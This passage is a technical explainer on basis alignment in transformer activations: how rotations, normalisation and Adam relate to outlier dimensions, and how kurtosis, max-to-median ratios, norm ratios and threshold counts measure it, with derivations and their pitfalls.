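# Measuring basis alignment of neural network activations and attributing it to its causes

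## What does it mean for activations to be aligned with coordinates?

Basis alignment is a statistical property of a trained neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Each position in a list is a coordinate. Activations are aligned with their coordinates when a measurement on them differs from the same measurement after a random rotation, which mixes all the coordinates together. In many networks, some coordinates behave differently from the rest. For example, a few may hold values many times larger than the others across many inputs, a pattern that a random rotation removes.

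Alignment matters in practice. Language models run at low numerical precision lose accuracy because of the oversized values. Researchers studying what a network has learned often examine one neuron at a time, which assumes that single neurons are special in some way. Why the alignment arises is harder to explain, because the mathematics of the usual language-model architecture gives little reason to expect it where it is most striking.

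### Vectors, axes and rotations

For each input, a layer of a network outputs a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ whose entries are the layer's activations. The width $d$ ranges from a few hundred in small language models to tens of thousands in large ones. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The standard basis has one axis for each column, and so one for each neuron (or "channel", where "neuron" fits badly).

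A rotation replaces these axes with another perpendicular set. It multiplies every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning $R^\top R = I$. This changes the vectors' coordinates but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we plot each input as a point with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the points form a long, thin ellipse along the horizontal axis, the first neuron might range from −20 to 20 while the second stays between −1 and 1, which makes the first an obvious outlier. If we then rotate the points by 45 degrees and keep the axes fixed, the distances between points don't change, but both neurons now range over roughly ±14 and neither stands out.

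A cloud of activations shaped like a plus sign is also aligned with the coordinates. Each dot lies on one of the two axes, so one neuron is active while the other is near zero. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees turns the plus sign into an X, and every dot then has two coordinates of equal size. A round cloud looks the same at every angle, so it has no particular direction that could align with an axis.

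The effect grows with the number of dimensions. A vector of length 100 that points along one axis of a 1,280-dimensional space has one coordinate of 100 and 1,279 zeros. After a random rotation, its coordinates have a typical magnitude of about $100/\sqrt{1280}$, or 2.8.

### The parts of a network

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of linear maps, which multiply a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Applying a rotation $R$ to $x$ doesn't change the output if the weights are adjusted to compensate. If $x$ becomes $Rx$ and $W$ becomes $WR^\top$, the product is $WR^\top R x = Wx$.

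An elementwise nonlinearity applies one nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so its output depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ counterclockwise by 45 degrees, we get about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

Language models mostly use the transformer architecture, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token by itself, and both kinds read from the stream and add their results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,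 stressed that all this reading and writing goes through linear maps. For a feed-forward layer, with normalisation left out,

$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

where $f$ is an elementwise nonlinearity. It acts on the neurons inside the layer and never on the stream directly. One could therefore rotate the stream, replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, treat the attention matrices and the maps at either end of the network likewise, and obtain a model with exactly the same outputs. The numbers in its stream would be completely different.

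Normalisation layers complicate this a little. They rescale the vector before a layer reads it (in some designs, after the layer has written), which helps to keep training stable. He and colleagues cover the common kinds with one formula:

$$\text{Norm}(x) = \frac{x - c\,\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma(x)$ is their root-mean-square size after any centring, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm sets $c = 1$ and learns a scale $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$ for every coordinate. RMSNorm sets $c = 0$ and drops the bias. The separate scales in $\gamma$ let both treat coordinates differently. Single-scale RMSNorm replaces $\gamma$ with one shared number $\alpha$ and computes $\alpha x / \text{RMS}(x)$, where $\text{RMS}(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of $x$. Rotating $x$ doesn't change that size, so the layer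 acts the same way in every rotated basis.

In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues treated normalisation as a minor obstacle. Centring and the learned scales and biases are fixed operations, so one can merge them into the next layer's weights, leaving only division by a single number.

### Two ways to train it

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. The gradient $g_t$ lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter at step $t$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient on a small random batch of data and moves against it, with a learning rate $\eta$:

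$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t.$$

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

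The symbols $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are unrelated to those in the normalisation formulas. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

Every operation here, including the square and the division, works on one parameter at a time. When a parameter's gradient is steady, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so the parameter moves by about $\alpha$ per step whatever the gradient's size. Two parameters with steady gradients of 100 and 0.01 therefore move at about the same speed under Adam, whereas under SGD the first moves 10,000 times faster. Because Adam rescales each parameter separately, its updates depend on the axes in which the software stores the parameters, while SGD's do not. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still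 ranks Adam among the most commonly used optimisers of its kind, so if this dependence affects activations, it does so in a great many networks.

### The outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that a few coordinates dominate the layer outputs of BERT, an early transformer for text, and of its relatives. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its LayerNorm scale and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381, met this test. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, setting 48 normalisation parameters at the outlier positions to zero raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while doing the same at random positions raised it only to 2.00.

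They note in a footnote that two published copies of BERT-base with the same configuration had their outliers at different positions, so number 308 has no special role in the design. We still need to explain why the large values fall on any one coordinate at all, since they could equally well lie along a direction that involves all 768.

The finding became widely known through work on compression. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large language models with 8-bit integers, using only 255 levels from −127 to 127. The simplest scheme scales a block of numbers so that its largest entry lands on 127. One huge entry then shrinks the ordinary ones so much that they round to zero. They traced the failure of such schemes in larger models to coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than elsewhere. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude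 of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in six coordinates.

Removing these outliers (at most seven coordinates in any model examined) raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. The share of layers affected by outliers jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but it rose smoothly when plotted against perplexity instead of model size.

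Dettmers and colleagues took these measurements on the vectors that enter the attention projections and the first half of each feed-forward layer. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured the stream itself, which had 1,280 coordinates in their 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one value above 6 somewhere in the test batch. That is many more than six or seven, but the rule for counting a coordinate was also looser, since one such value was enough.

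Dettmers and colleagues had asked how the outliers affect a model, and in 2023 Elhage and colleagues asked why the outliers lie along coordinates. Every layer reads and writes the residual stream through arbitrary linear maps, so a large feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate, which is under 3% when $d = 1280$. Something in the model or its training must be breaking the symmetry between directions. Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm and rounding error as explanations, found neither convincing, and provisionally concluded that Adam was the most likely remaining cause, though they had not trained a model without it.

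### Privileged, aligned, interpretable

Discussions of basis alignment often conflate three claims: that a basis is privileged, that activations are aligned with it, and that individual neurons represent single concepts.

A basis is privileged if something in a network's architecture or training procedure treats its directions differently from others, as ReLU does with the neurons it acts on. Only measurement can show whether the activations actually lie along those directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small artificial networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that a privileged basis may encourage features (properties of the input that a network represents as directions) to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

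Inferring privilege from alignment is safer than the reverse. If the starting weights, the architecture and every training step treated all rotated bases alike, an aligned network would be no more probable than any of its rotated copies, and its special directions would fall on the standard axes only by coincidence. Alignment in measured activations is therefore evidence that at least one of these factors favors the standard basis, but it doesn't show which one.

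The literature uses the term "privileged basis" inconsistently. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined a privileged basis by the architecture alone and listed the residual stream among the vectors that lack one. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues used the kurtosis of the stream's activations, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, to infer that it does have a privileged basis. The two conclusions are compatible if training, as well as architecture, can privilege a basis.

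Alignment is even weaker evidence that a coordinate represents a concept. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the outlying values appeared at about three quarters of all token positions. A coordinate with huge values on most tokens of most texts is strongly aligned, but it hardly distinguishes sentences that contain a particular concept from those that don't. Neurons inside feed-forward layers have a privileged basis, but many are "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues suggest superposition as one explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so some neurons respond to several features.

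### The other "basis alignment"

Papers on optimisation use the phrase for something else. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, write a broad family of training methods as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, P g_t, \qquad P = U D^p U^\top,$$

where $U$ is a set of perpendicular directions in the space of parameters, $D$ holds one scaling factor for each direction, and $p$ is a fixed power. Plain gradient descent has $P = I$. Adam rescales along the parameter axes themselves, so for Adam $U = I$. Basis alignment, in this literature, is the match between $U$ and the directions in which the loss curves most and least, which Liu and colleagues take from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the loss's second derivatives.

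A two-parameter version of one of their examples shows how the match can fail. Let the curvature matrix be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's diagonal entries are both 1, so the loss has curvature 1 along each parameter axis. But the curvature is 2 along the 45-degree line between the axes and 0 perpendicular to it. A method that uses only the diagonal entries can't detect this valley.

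This quantity describes the loss as a function of the parameters, of which a large model has billions. Activation alignment concerns the vectors inside one layer, which have perhaps a few thousand coordinates, and measuring it on a trained model requires no gradients. The two are easy to confuse because Adam comes up in discussions of both, but a score for one does not measure the other.

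## How does activation kurtosis detect alignment, and when does it mislead?

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the mean fourth power of the numbers divided by the square of their mean square, usually after subtracting the mean from each number. The fourth power makes large values count for much more than small ones, and the denominator cancels the scale, so doubling every number leaves the kurtosis unchanged. Numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) have a kurtosis of 3.

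In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis instead of counting values above 6, because that threshold is arbitrary. But papers use "kurtosis" for different quantities. A layer's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and papers compute kurtosis over a row, over a summary of the columns, or over the whole table.

### Three definitions

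Token-wise kurtosis uses one row at a time. For a token's activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$K_{\text{token}}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2\right)^2},$$

and one then averages over many tokens. The ratio is 1 when all coordinates have the same magnitude and $d$ when only one of them is nonzero. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis token by token in this way. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, do the same for every layer and position, but first subtract the mean of the token's coordinates. The subtraction matters only if the coordinates share a sizeable offset. For example, Gaussian coordinates whose mean equals their standard deviation score 3 with centring and 2.5 without.

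Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, define it for a random variable $v$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their definition amounts to

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{4}\right] - 3.$$

The formula doesn't specify whether the samples of $v$ are one token's coordinates, one coordinate's values over many tokens, or all values pooled together. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) likewise measures magnitude by "the excess kurtosis of the activations", and uses a separate ratio to check whether the same coordinates are large on every token. Below, excess kurtosis means token-wise kurtosis minus 3.

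Channel-RMS kurtosis, which He and colleagues use, summarises each column first. Let $X_{\alpha,j}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on input $\alpha$, with $n$ inputs in all. Then

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} X_{\alpha,j}^2}, \qquad K_{\text{chan}} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This also runs from 1 to $d$. They leave out centring for simplicity and report that including it makes no qualitative difference.

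The order of the averaging matters a lot. Here is what the definitions give for three artificial layers with 768 neurons:

| Activations | Token-wise | Excess | Channel-RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians of equal size | about 3 | about 0 | about 1 |
| One neuron active per token, each neuron equally often | 768 | 765 | 1 |
| The same single neuron active on every token | 768 | 765 | 768 |

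In the middle row, the activations are about as aligned with the axes as they can be, yet channel-RMS kurtosis takes its lowest possible value because every neuron has the same root-mean-square size. Channel-RMS kurtosis responds to neurons that are larger than others over the whole dataset. Token-wise kurtosis also responds to neurons that are only sparse, or usually near zero and occasionally large. When all tokens have the same length, the channel-RMS value cannot exceed the average token-wise value, because averaging over tokens first can only reduce the peaks.

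No fixed factor converts one kind of kurtosis into the other. He et al. report a kurtosis of 1.2 for their least outlier-prone 125-million-parameter model, while Kaul et al. report about 3.0 for theirs at 1.4 billion. A reader who took both numbers as token-wise kurtosis would think that the first model's activations had unusually light tails, but each number is close to the lowest value its own definition gives in practice.

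### Why a random basis gives 3

Elhage and colleagues argue that activations should have a kurtosis of 3 if no basis is privileged. In that case, each feature should point in a random direction. Drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to unit length gives a random direction, so the coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian samples. An activation vector is a sum of features multiplied by their strengths, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so its coordinates should also look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3.

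One can reach the same number without assuming anything about features. Take any fixed nonzero vector $x$ and apply a uniformly random rotation. The result is $\|x\|u$, where $u$ is a uniformly random unit vector, and the length cancels in the kurtosis. To find the average of $u_i^4$, write a vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussians as its length times its direction, $z = \|z\|u$. The two parts are independent, so

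$$\mathbb{E}[z_i^4] = \mathbb{E}[\|z\|^4]\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^4], \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 3 = d(d+2)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i^4].$$

Substituting this into the uncentred formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[K_{\text{token}}(Rx)\right] = d \cdot d \cdot \frac{3}{d(d+2)} = \frac{3d}{d+2}.$$

At $d = 1280$ this is 2.995. Centring changes the formula to $3(d-1)/(d+1)$, which gives the same value to three decimal places. As a check in two dimensions, the uncentred formula gives 1.5, which matches the average of $2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$ over all angles.

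The kurtosis of a single randomly rotated vector varies around 2.995, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/d}$ for large $d$, or 0.14 at a width of 1,280. At that width, chance could explain a reading of 3.2 but not one of 30. Averaging over tokens reduces this variation if the tokens point in different directions. If one shared direction dominates them all, adding more tokens barely reduces it, and it helps to average over several random rotations instead.

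### The rotation control

Elhage and colleagues tested the prediction on their 200-million-parameter model. The kurtosis of its residual-stream activations was far above 3. After they applied one fixed random rotation to the activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for compressing models, made a similar comparison on Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The vectors that attention and feed-forward layers read from the residual stream had a kurtosis above 200 in many layers before rotation and about 3 in all of them afterwards. With weights and activations cut to 4 bits, the best of 100 random rotations still beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy, although any random rotation should bring the kurtosis near 3.

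The derivation above shows that the rotated score is about 3 for any activations, so the control by itself provides no information about the network. The evidence for alignment is the gap between the original and rotated scores. The control also confirms that the calculation works as intended, and it shows that the high score comes from how the activations are oriented relative to the axes.

An aligned vector can also have lower kurtosis than it would after a random rotation. If every coordinate of a vector is +1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1, and a random rotation raises it to about 3. This counts as alignment under the definition of basis alignment because the vector points along a diagonal of the standard axes. Researchers focus on scores above 3 because outliers produce them.

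### The baseline for channel-RMS kurtosis

A random rotation does not bring channel-RMS kurtosis to 3, and usually not to 1 either. The derivation of the baseline below is new and unpublished, so it comes with some checks.

Let $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$ be the matrix of average products between pairs of neurons, without subtracting means. Its diagonal entries are $C_{jj} = s_j^2$, so

$$K_{\text{chan}} = \frac{d\sum_j C_{jj}^2}{(\operatorname{Tr} C)^2},$$

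where the trace $\operatorname{Tr} C$ is the sum of the diagonal. A rotation replaces $C$ with $RCR^\top$, which leaves the trace alone but changes the individual diagonal entries. Each new entry equals $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $C$ and $u$ is again a random unit vector. We already have $\mathbb{E}[u_i^4] = 3/(d(d+2))$, and the same method gives $\mathbb{E}[u_i^2u_k^2] = 1/(d(d+2))$ for $i \neq k$. Hence

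$$\mathbb{E}\left[(RCR^\top)_{jj}^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{Tr}(C^2) + (\operatorname{Tr} C)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[K_{\text{chan}}\right] = \frac{d}{d+2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\text{PR}}\right), \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{Tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(C^2)}.$$

The participation ratio PR is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. It ranges from 1, when all activations lie on one line, to $d$, when they spread equally in every direction. For a wide layer, the baseline is about $1 + 2/\text{PR}$, which lies between 1 and 3.

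The formula is correct at both extremes. If the activations spread equally in all directions, then $\text{PR} = d$ and the formula gives exactly 1, because rotating them doesn't change their distribution. If they all lie on one line, then $\text{PR} = 1$ and the formula gives $3d/(d+2)$, which matches the token-wise result because every token is then a multiple of the same vector.

He et al. provide another check by analysing Gaussian activations that are independent across neurons but have the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair of inputs. They prove that the expected fourth moment in their definition approaches $1 + 2\rho^2$ as the number of inputs grows, while the second moment stays at 1. This set-up has no preferred axes, so its score should equal the rotation baseline. It does in a wide layer, because the part that all inputs share points in one direction and holds a fraction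 $\rho$ of the total squared activation, so $\operatorname{Tr}(C^2) \approx (\rho \operatorname{Tr} C)^2$ and $\text{PR} \approx 1/\rho^2$.

The matrix $C$ also limits how high channel-RMS kurtosis can go. Its squared diagonal entries can't add up to more than all its squared entries, so no rotation can raise the kurtosis above $d/\text{PR}$, its value along the principal axes of the cloud. For a layer with 768 neurons and $\text{PR} = 10$, a random basis scores about 1.2, and the highest possible score is about 77. Kaul and colleagues use the principal directions similarly for token-wise kurtosis. They rotate each layer's output onto these directions in a 350-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, and plot the resulting kurtosis as a guide to how high a rotation could push it.

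The correction hardly matters for the most extreme layers, because a channel-RMS kurtosis of 600 is far from random whether the baseline is 1 or 3. But a score of 1.2, 2 or 2.5 could mean weak alignment or none, and distinguishing the two requires PR or an actual rotation.

### High scores without learning

An untrained ReLU layer with random weights can have a kurtosis well above 3. Suppose the inputs to the ReLU are independent standard Gaussians, so half the outputs are zero and the rest follow the positive half of the bell curve. The mean is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, the variance is 0.341, and the fourth moment about the mean is 0.628. The centred kurtosis is $0.628/0.341^2 \approx 5.4$, and the uncentred kurtosis is exactly 6.

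The high score reflects real alignment, since rotating the outputs lowers it to about 3, but it is not evidence that training produced that alignment. Attributing alignment to training requires comparing the trained layer with both a rotated copy and the same layer before training.

In the same example, every neuron has the same root-mean-square size, so the channel-RMS kurtosis is 1 and the layer looks entirely unaligned. But because the outputs are never negative, they share a large component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The participation ratio is therefore only $\pi^2 \approx 9.9$ in a wide layer, and the rotated baseline is about 1.2. The standard basis thus scores lower than a random one, which is easy to miss if one looks only for large values.

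The layer's output matrix mixes the neurons' values before they reach the residual stream, so little of this kurtosis may remain there. Ji and colleagues prove that if the values entering a dense orthogonal matrix are independent and have excess kurtosis $\gamma$, the values leaving it have excess kurtosis of order $\gamma/d$. This is essentially due to the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent contributions looks Gaussian if none of them dominates. For a ReLU layer with an excess of 2.4 and a width of 1,280, the excess after mixing would be only a few thousandths. They assume independent coordinates, which they describe as an approximation, and trained neurons often fire together. Still, the result suggests that the shape of the ReLU is not enough to explain scores in the hundreds in the residual stream.

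Pooling causes a more serious false alarm. Suppose someone puts the coordinates of all tokens into one large sample and computes a single kurtosis. If each token's coordinates are Gaussian with variance $q$, and $q$ differs between tokens, the pooled kurtosis is

$$3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[q])^2}.$$

Suppose one token in a hundred has an activation vector ten times as long as the others, so its variance is 100 and theirs is 1. The kurtosis across all tokens is then about 76, even though each token on its own has a kurtosis of 3 and there is no basis alignment.

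A rotation control reveals this mistake. Rotations preserve the length of each token's activation vector, so the pooled score stays at about 76 in any basis and is therefore not evidence of alignment. Comparing it only with the textbook value of 3 would wrongly suggest that the basis is aligned. Normalising the vectors to the same length before computing kurtosis also prevents the mistake. The SpinQuant measurements largely avoid it because they use layer inputs that have already been normalised.

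### Aligned activations that score 3

Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. Their example is a network whose features have Gaussian activations. Suppose each neuron represents one feature, and the features are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The features line up perfectly with the axes, but rotating the activations leaves their distribution unchanged. No statistic computed from the activations alone could therefore find the special axes without knowledge of what the features are. Strictly speaking, the basis in this case may be privileged even though the activations are not aligned with it.

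In other cases, kurtosis fails to detect alignment that is present. For example, if each neuron is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, its second and fourth moments are both 1/3, so its kurtosis is $(1/3)/(1/3)^2 = 3$. Kurtosis is still about 3 after rotation, but a histogram would show the alignment, because the activations take only three values in the standard basis and a smooth range of values after rotation.

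The example depends on how often the neurons are active. If a neuron is nonzero with probability $p$ and takes only the values ±1 when active, its kurtosis is $1/p$, which is 100 for a neuron active 1% of the time and 2 for one active half the time. Light-tailed neurons can also offset heavy-tailed ones in the same layer, leaving the overall kurtosis near 3. Elhage and colleagues expect many features to be sparse, which should make such coincidences uncommon. But this is an assumption about what networks learn, and dense features may well exist.

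Ji and colleagues point out that different distributions can have the same excess kurtosis, and they report histograms and negentropy alongside it. Negentropy measures how much less random a distribution is than a Gaussian with the same variance, so it depends on the distribution's whole shape, not only its fourth moment. It would be far from zero for the three-valued neurons above.

### One coordinate, one token

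Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a single large coordinate can almost entirely determine it. For example, a vector might have 1,279 Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1 and one coordinate of 20, a ratio similar to the one Dettmers and colleagues saw in large models. The large coordinate supplies about a quarter of the sum of squares but 98% of the sum of fourth powers, and it raises the kurtosis from about 3 to about 74.

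A layer in which every neuron is silent 96% of the time and Gaussian when active has nearly the same kurtosis, $3/0.04 = 75$. That layer is sparse in all 1,280 coordinates, whereas the first has a single outlier dimension and 1,279 unremarkable ones. Kurtosis can't distinguish the two, though any account of what causes alignment would have to treat them differently.

The highest possible score also grows with the width of the layer, which complicates comparisons between models. Kaul and colleagues model an activation vector as one large entry $\alpha$ plus standard Gaussian noise. When $\alpha$ equals the width $D$, they find

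$$K = D - 4 + \frac{12}{D} - \frac{6}{D^2},$$

so kurtosis rises almost in proportion to width. They conclude that larger models should have higher kurtosis, and in their GPT-2 models trained with Adam it does rise. On all tokens after the first, the average over layers is 78, 142, 162 and 352 at widths of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048. But dividing by the width gives 0.15, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. On that reading the larger models are not much more dominated by their outliers than the smaller ones. Their scale simply goes higher.

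The first token of a sequence should be measured separately because its kurtosis can be much higher than that of other tokens. In the same 768-wide model, the first token had a kurtosis of 515, against 142 for the other tokens, and its largest activation averaged about 7,000, against about 1,000. The pattern also appears in larger models. Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 1,227 on the first token and 55 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,228 and 69 in its instruction-tuned version.

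Kurtosis at the first token and kurtosis at the other tokens seem to have partly different causes. In a standard transformer, each attention head's weights over tokens must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the head. When Kaul and colleagues let the weights sum to less than one, the first-token kurtosis of the 768-wide model fell from 515 to 175, but the kurtosis for the other tokens barely changed, from 142 to 144. Averaging over all positions would have hidden this difference.

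The mixing is worst when the remaining tokens have little alignment. If the first token of a 128-token sequence scores 450 and the others score 3, the average is 6.5. This looks like mild alignment throughout the text, even though alignment is strong at the first position and absent elsewhere.

Averaging squared activations before taking the kurtosis, as channel-RMS kurtosis does, gives extra weight to tokens with large activations. In the 1,024-wide GPT-2 model, the largest activation averaged about 40,000 on the first token and 3,800 on the others. If the same coordinate produces both values, the first token supplies roughly 30% of that coordinate's mean square in a 256-token sequence, although it is 0.4% of the tokens. Computing the score separately for the first position and for the rest avoids the problem under either definition.

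## What do max-to-median ratios, outlier counts and sparsity measures add?

Kurtosis alone can't distinguish one huge coordinate from widespread sparsity, so researchers also use other statistics. Most are easier to interpret than kurtosis, but they can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

### The largest value against a typical one

Alongside channel-RMS kurtosis, He and colleagues use the max-to-median ratio. For each token, one divides the largest absolute activation by the median absolute activation, and then averages over the $n$ tokens:

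$$\text{MMR}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} \frac{\max_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}{\operatorname{median}_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}.$$

The max-to-median ratio is 1 when all coordinates have the same magnitude, and it has no upper limit. It is useful for studying low-precision arithmetic, which loses accuracy when a few values are much larger than the rest. It is also easier to interpret than kurtosis, because a ratio of 200 means that the largest activation is 200 times the size of a typical one.

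Multiplying a token's whole vector by a constant leaves the max-to-median ratio unchanged. He and colleagues argue that any measure of outliers should be independent of scale in this way. In their own models at 130 million parameters, a design that normalises after each block had smaller activations in every block except the first than a design without standard normalisation layers, but much higher channel-RMS kurtosis. Overall activation size was therefore a poor guide to outliers.

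The max-to-median ratio stays well above 1 even after a random rotation, because the rotated coordinates look like Gaussian samples. Among 1,000 Gaussian samples, the largest magnitude averages about 3.44 standard deviations and the median magnitude is about 0.67, so the ratio is about 5.1. This baseline rises slowly with width, to about 5.6 at 4,096 coordinates.

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) computes the same ratio separately for each layer and token, and tracks it during training. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* averages each coordinate's absolute activation over all tokens before taking the ratio. Its "fixed-dimension ratio" is the largest of these means divided by their median, so a coordinate that is large only on rare tokens barely affects it.

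One experiment in that preprint shows how a single ratio can mislead. The 290-million-parameter model had a residual stream in two parts, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model reads its output. The protected part had a fixed-dimension ratio of 7.0, against 28.3 for a standard transformer with about the same loss. But its most prominent coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as over all tokens, while in the standard transformer the two sizes were nearly equal. The redesign had made the outlier smaller but also much more specific to the first token, whereas the ratio alone would suggest that it had mostly removed the outlier.

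### The share of the largest coordinate

Kaul and colleagues compare the largest coordinate with the length of the whole vector:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\max_i x_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

This norm ratio, $\rho$, is the largest coordinate's share of a vector's squared length, and it runs from $1/d$ to 1 for a vector with $d$ coordinates. The paper shows that $\rho$ is close to 1 for a vector with one very large coordinate plus Gaussian noise. An ideal rotation, which spreads the large coordinate evenly over all coordinates, lowers it to about $1/d$. A random rotation lowers it less, to about 0.012 (or $12/d$) at a width of 1,000, because a random direction still has some coordinates larger than others. The paper's layer-by-layer plots use the square root of $\rho$, so a plotted value of 0.7 means $\rho = 0.49$.

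The norm ratio also limits what token-wise kurtosis can be. The sum of fourth powers is at least the fourth power of the largest coordinate, and at most the largest square times the sum of squares. Without centring, this gives

$$d\rho^2 \le K_{\text{token}} \le d\rho.$$

If a token's kurtosis is close to $d\rho^2$, a single coordinate accounts for nearly all of it, but if the kurtosis is well above that value, several coordinates contribute.

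These limits help explain why the two measures usually move together. Kaul and colleagues calculated the correlation between kurtosis and the norm ratio across the layers of 22 models, once for the first token and once for the rest. Of the 44 coefficients, 43 lie between 0.846 and 0.998. The exception is 0.56, for the first token in a small Llama-style model that they trained with a modified attention function and optimiser. Its first-token kurtosis averaged only 4.2, so there were few outliers to compare. The lack of outliers can't fully explain the low coefficient, though, because a GPT-2 model with a first-token kurtosis of 3.1 had a coefficient of 0.998.

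He and colleagues report that channel-RMS kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio are "highly correlated". They base this on matching plots for the open Pythia language models, their own 1.2-billion-parameter models, and 130-million-parameter models with various normalisation layers. All the plots are of the residual stream, where outlier dimensions are common and activations are almost never exactly zero. The correlation may not hold inside feed-forward layers, where many neurons can be inactive on any given token.

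### Counting large values

The simplest approach is to choose a threshold and count the coordinates that reach it. Dettmers and colleagues chose a magnitude of 6 because their 8-bit method stopped losing accuracy once they kept every coordinate that reached this size at higher precision. They also required an outlier to appear in a minimum share of layers and token positions, and they set those minimums so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have a single outlier. The count of one for that model is therefore a result of how they set the rule, but the growth in larger models is still informative because the rule stayed the same.

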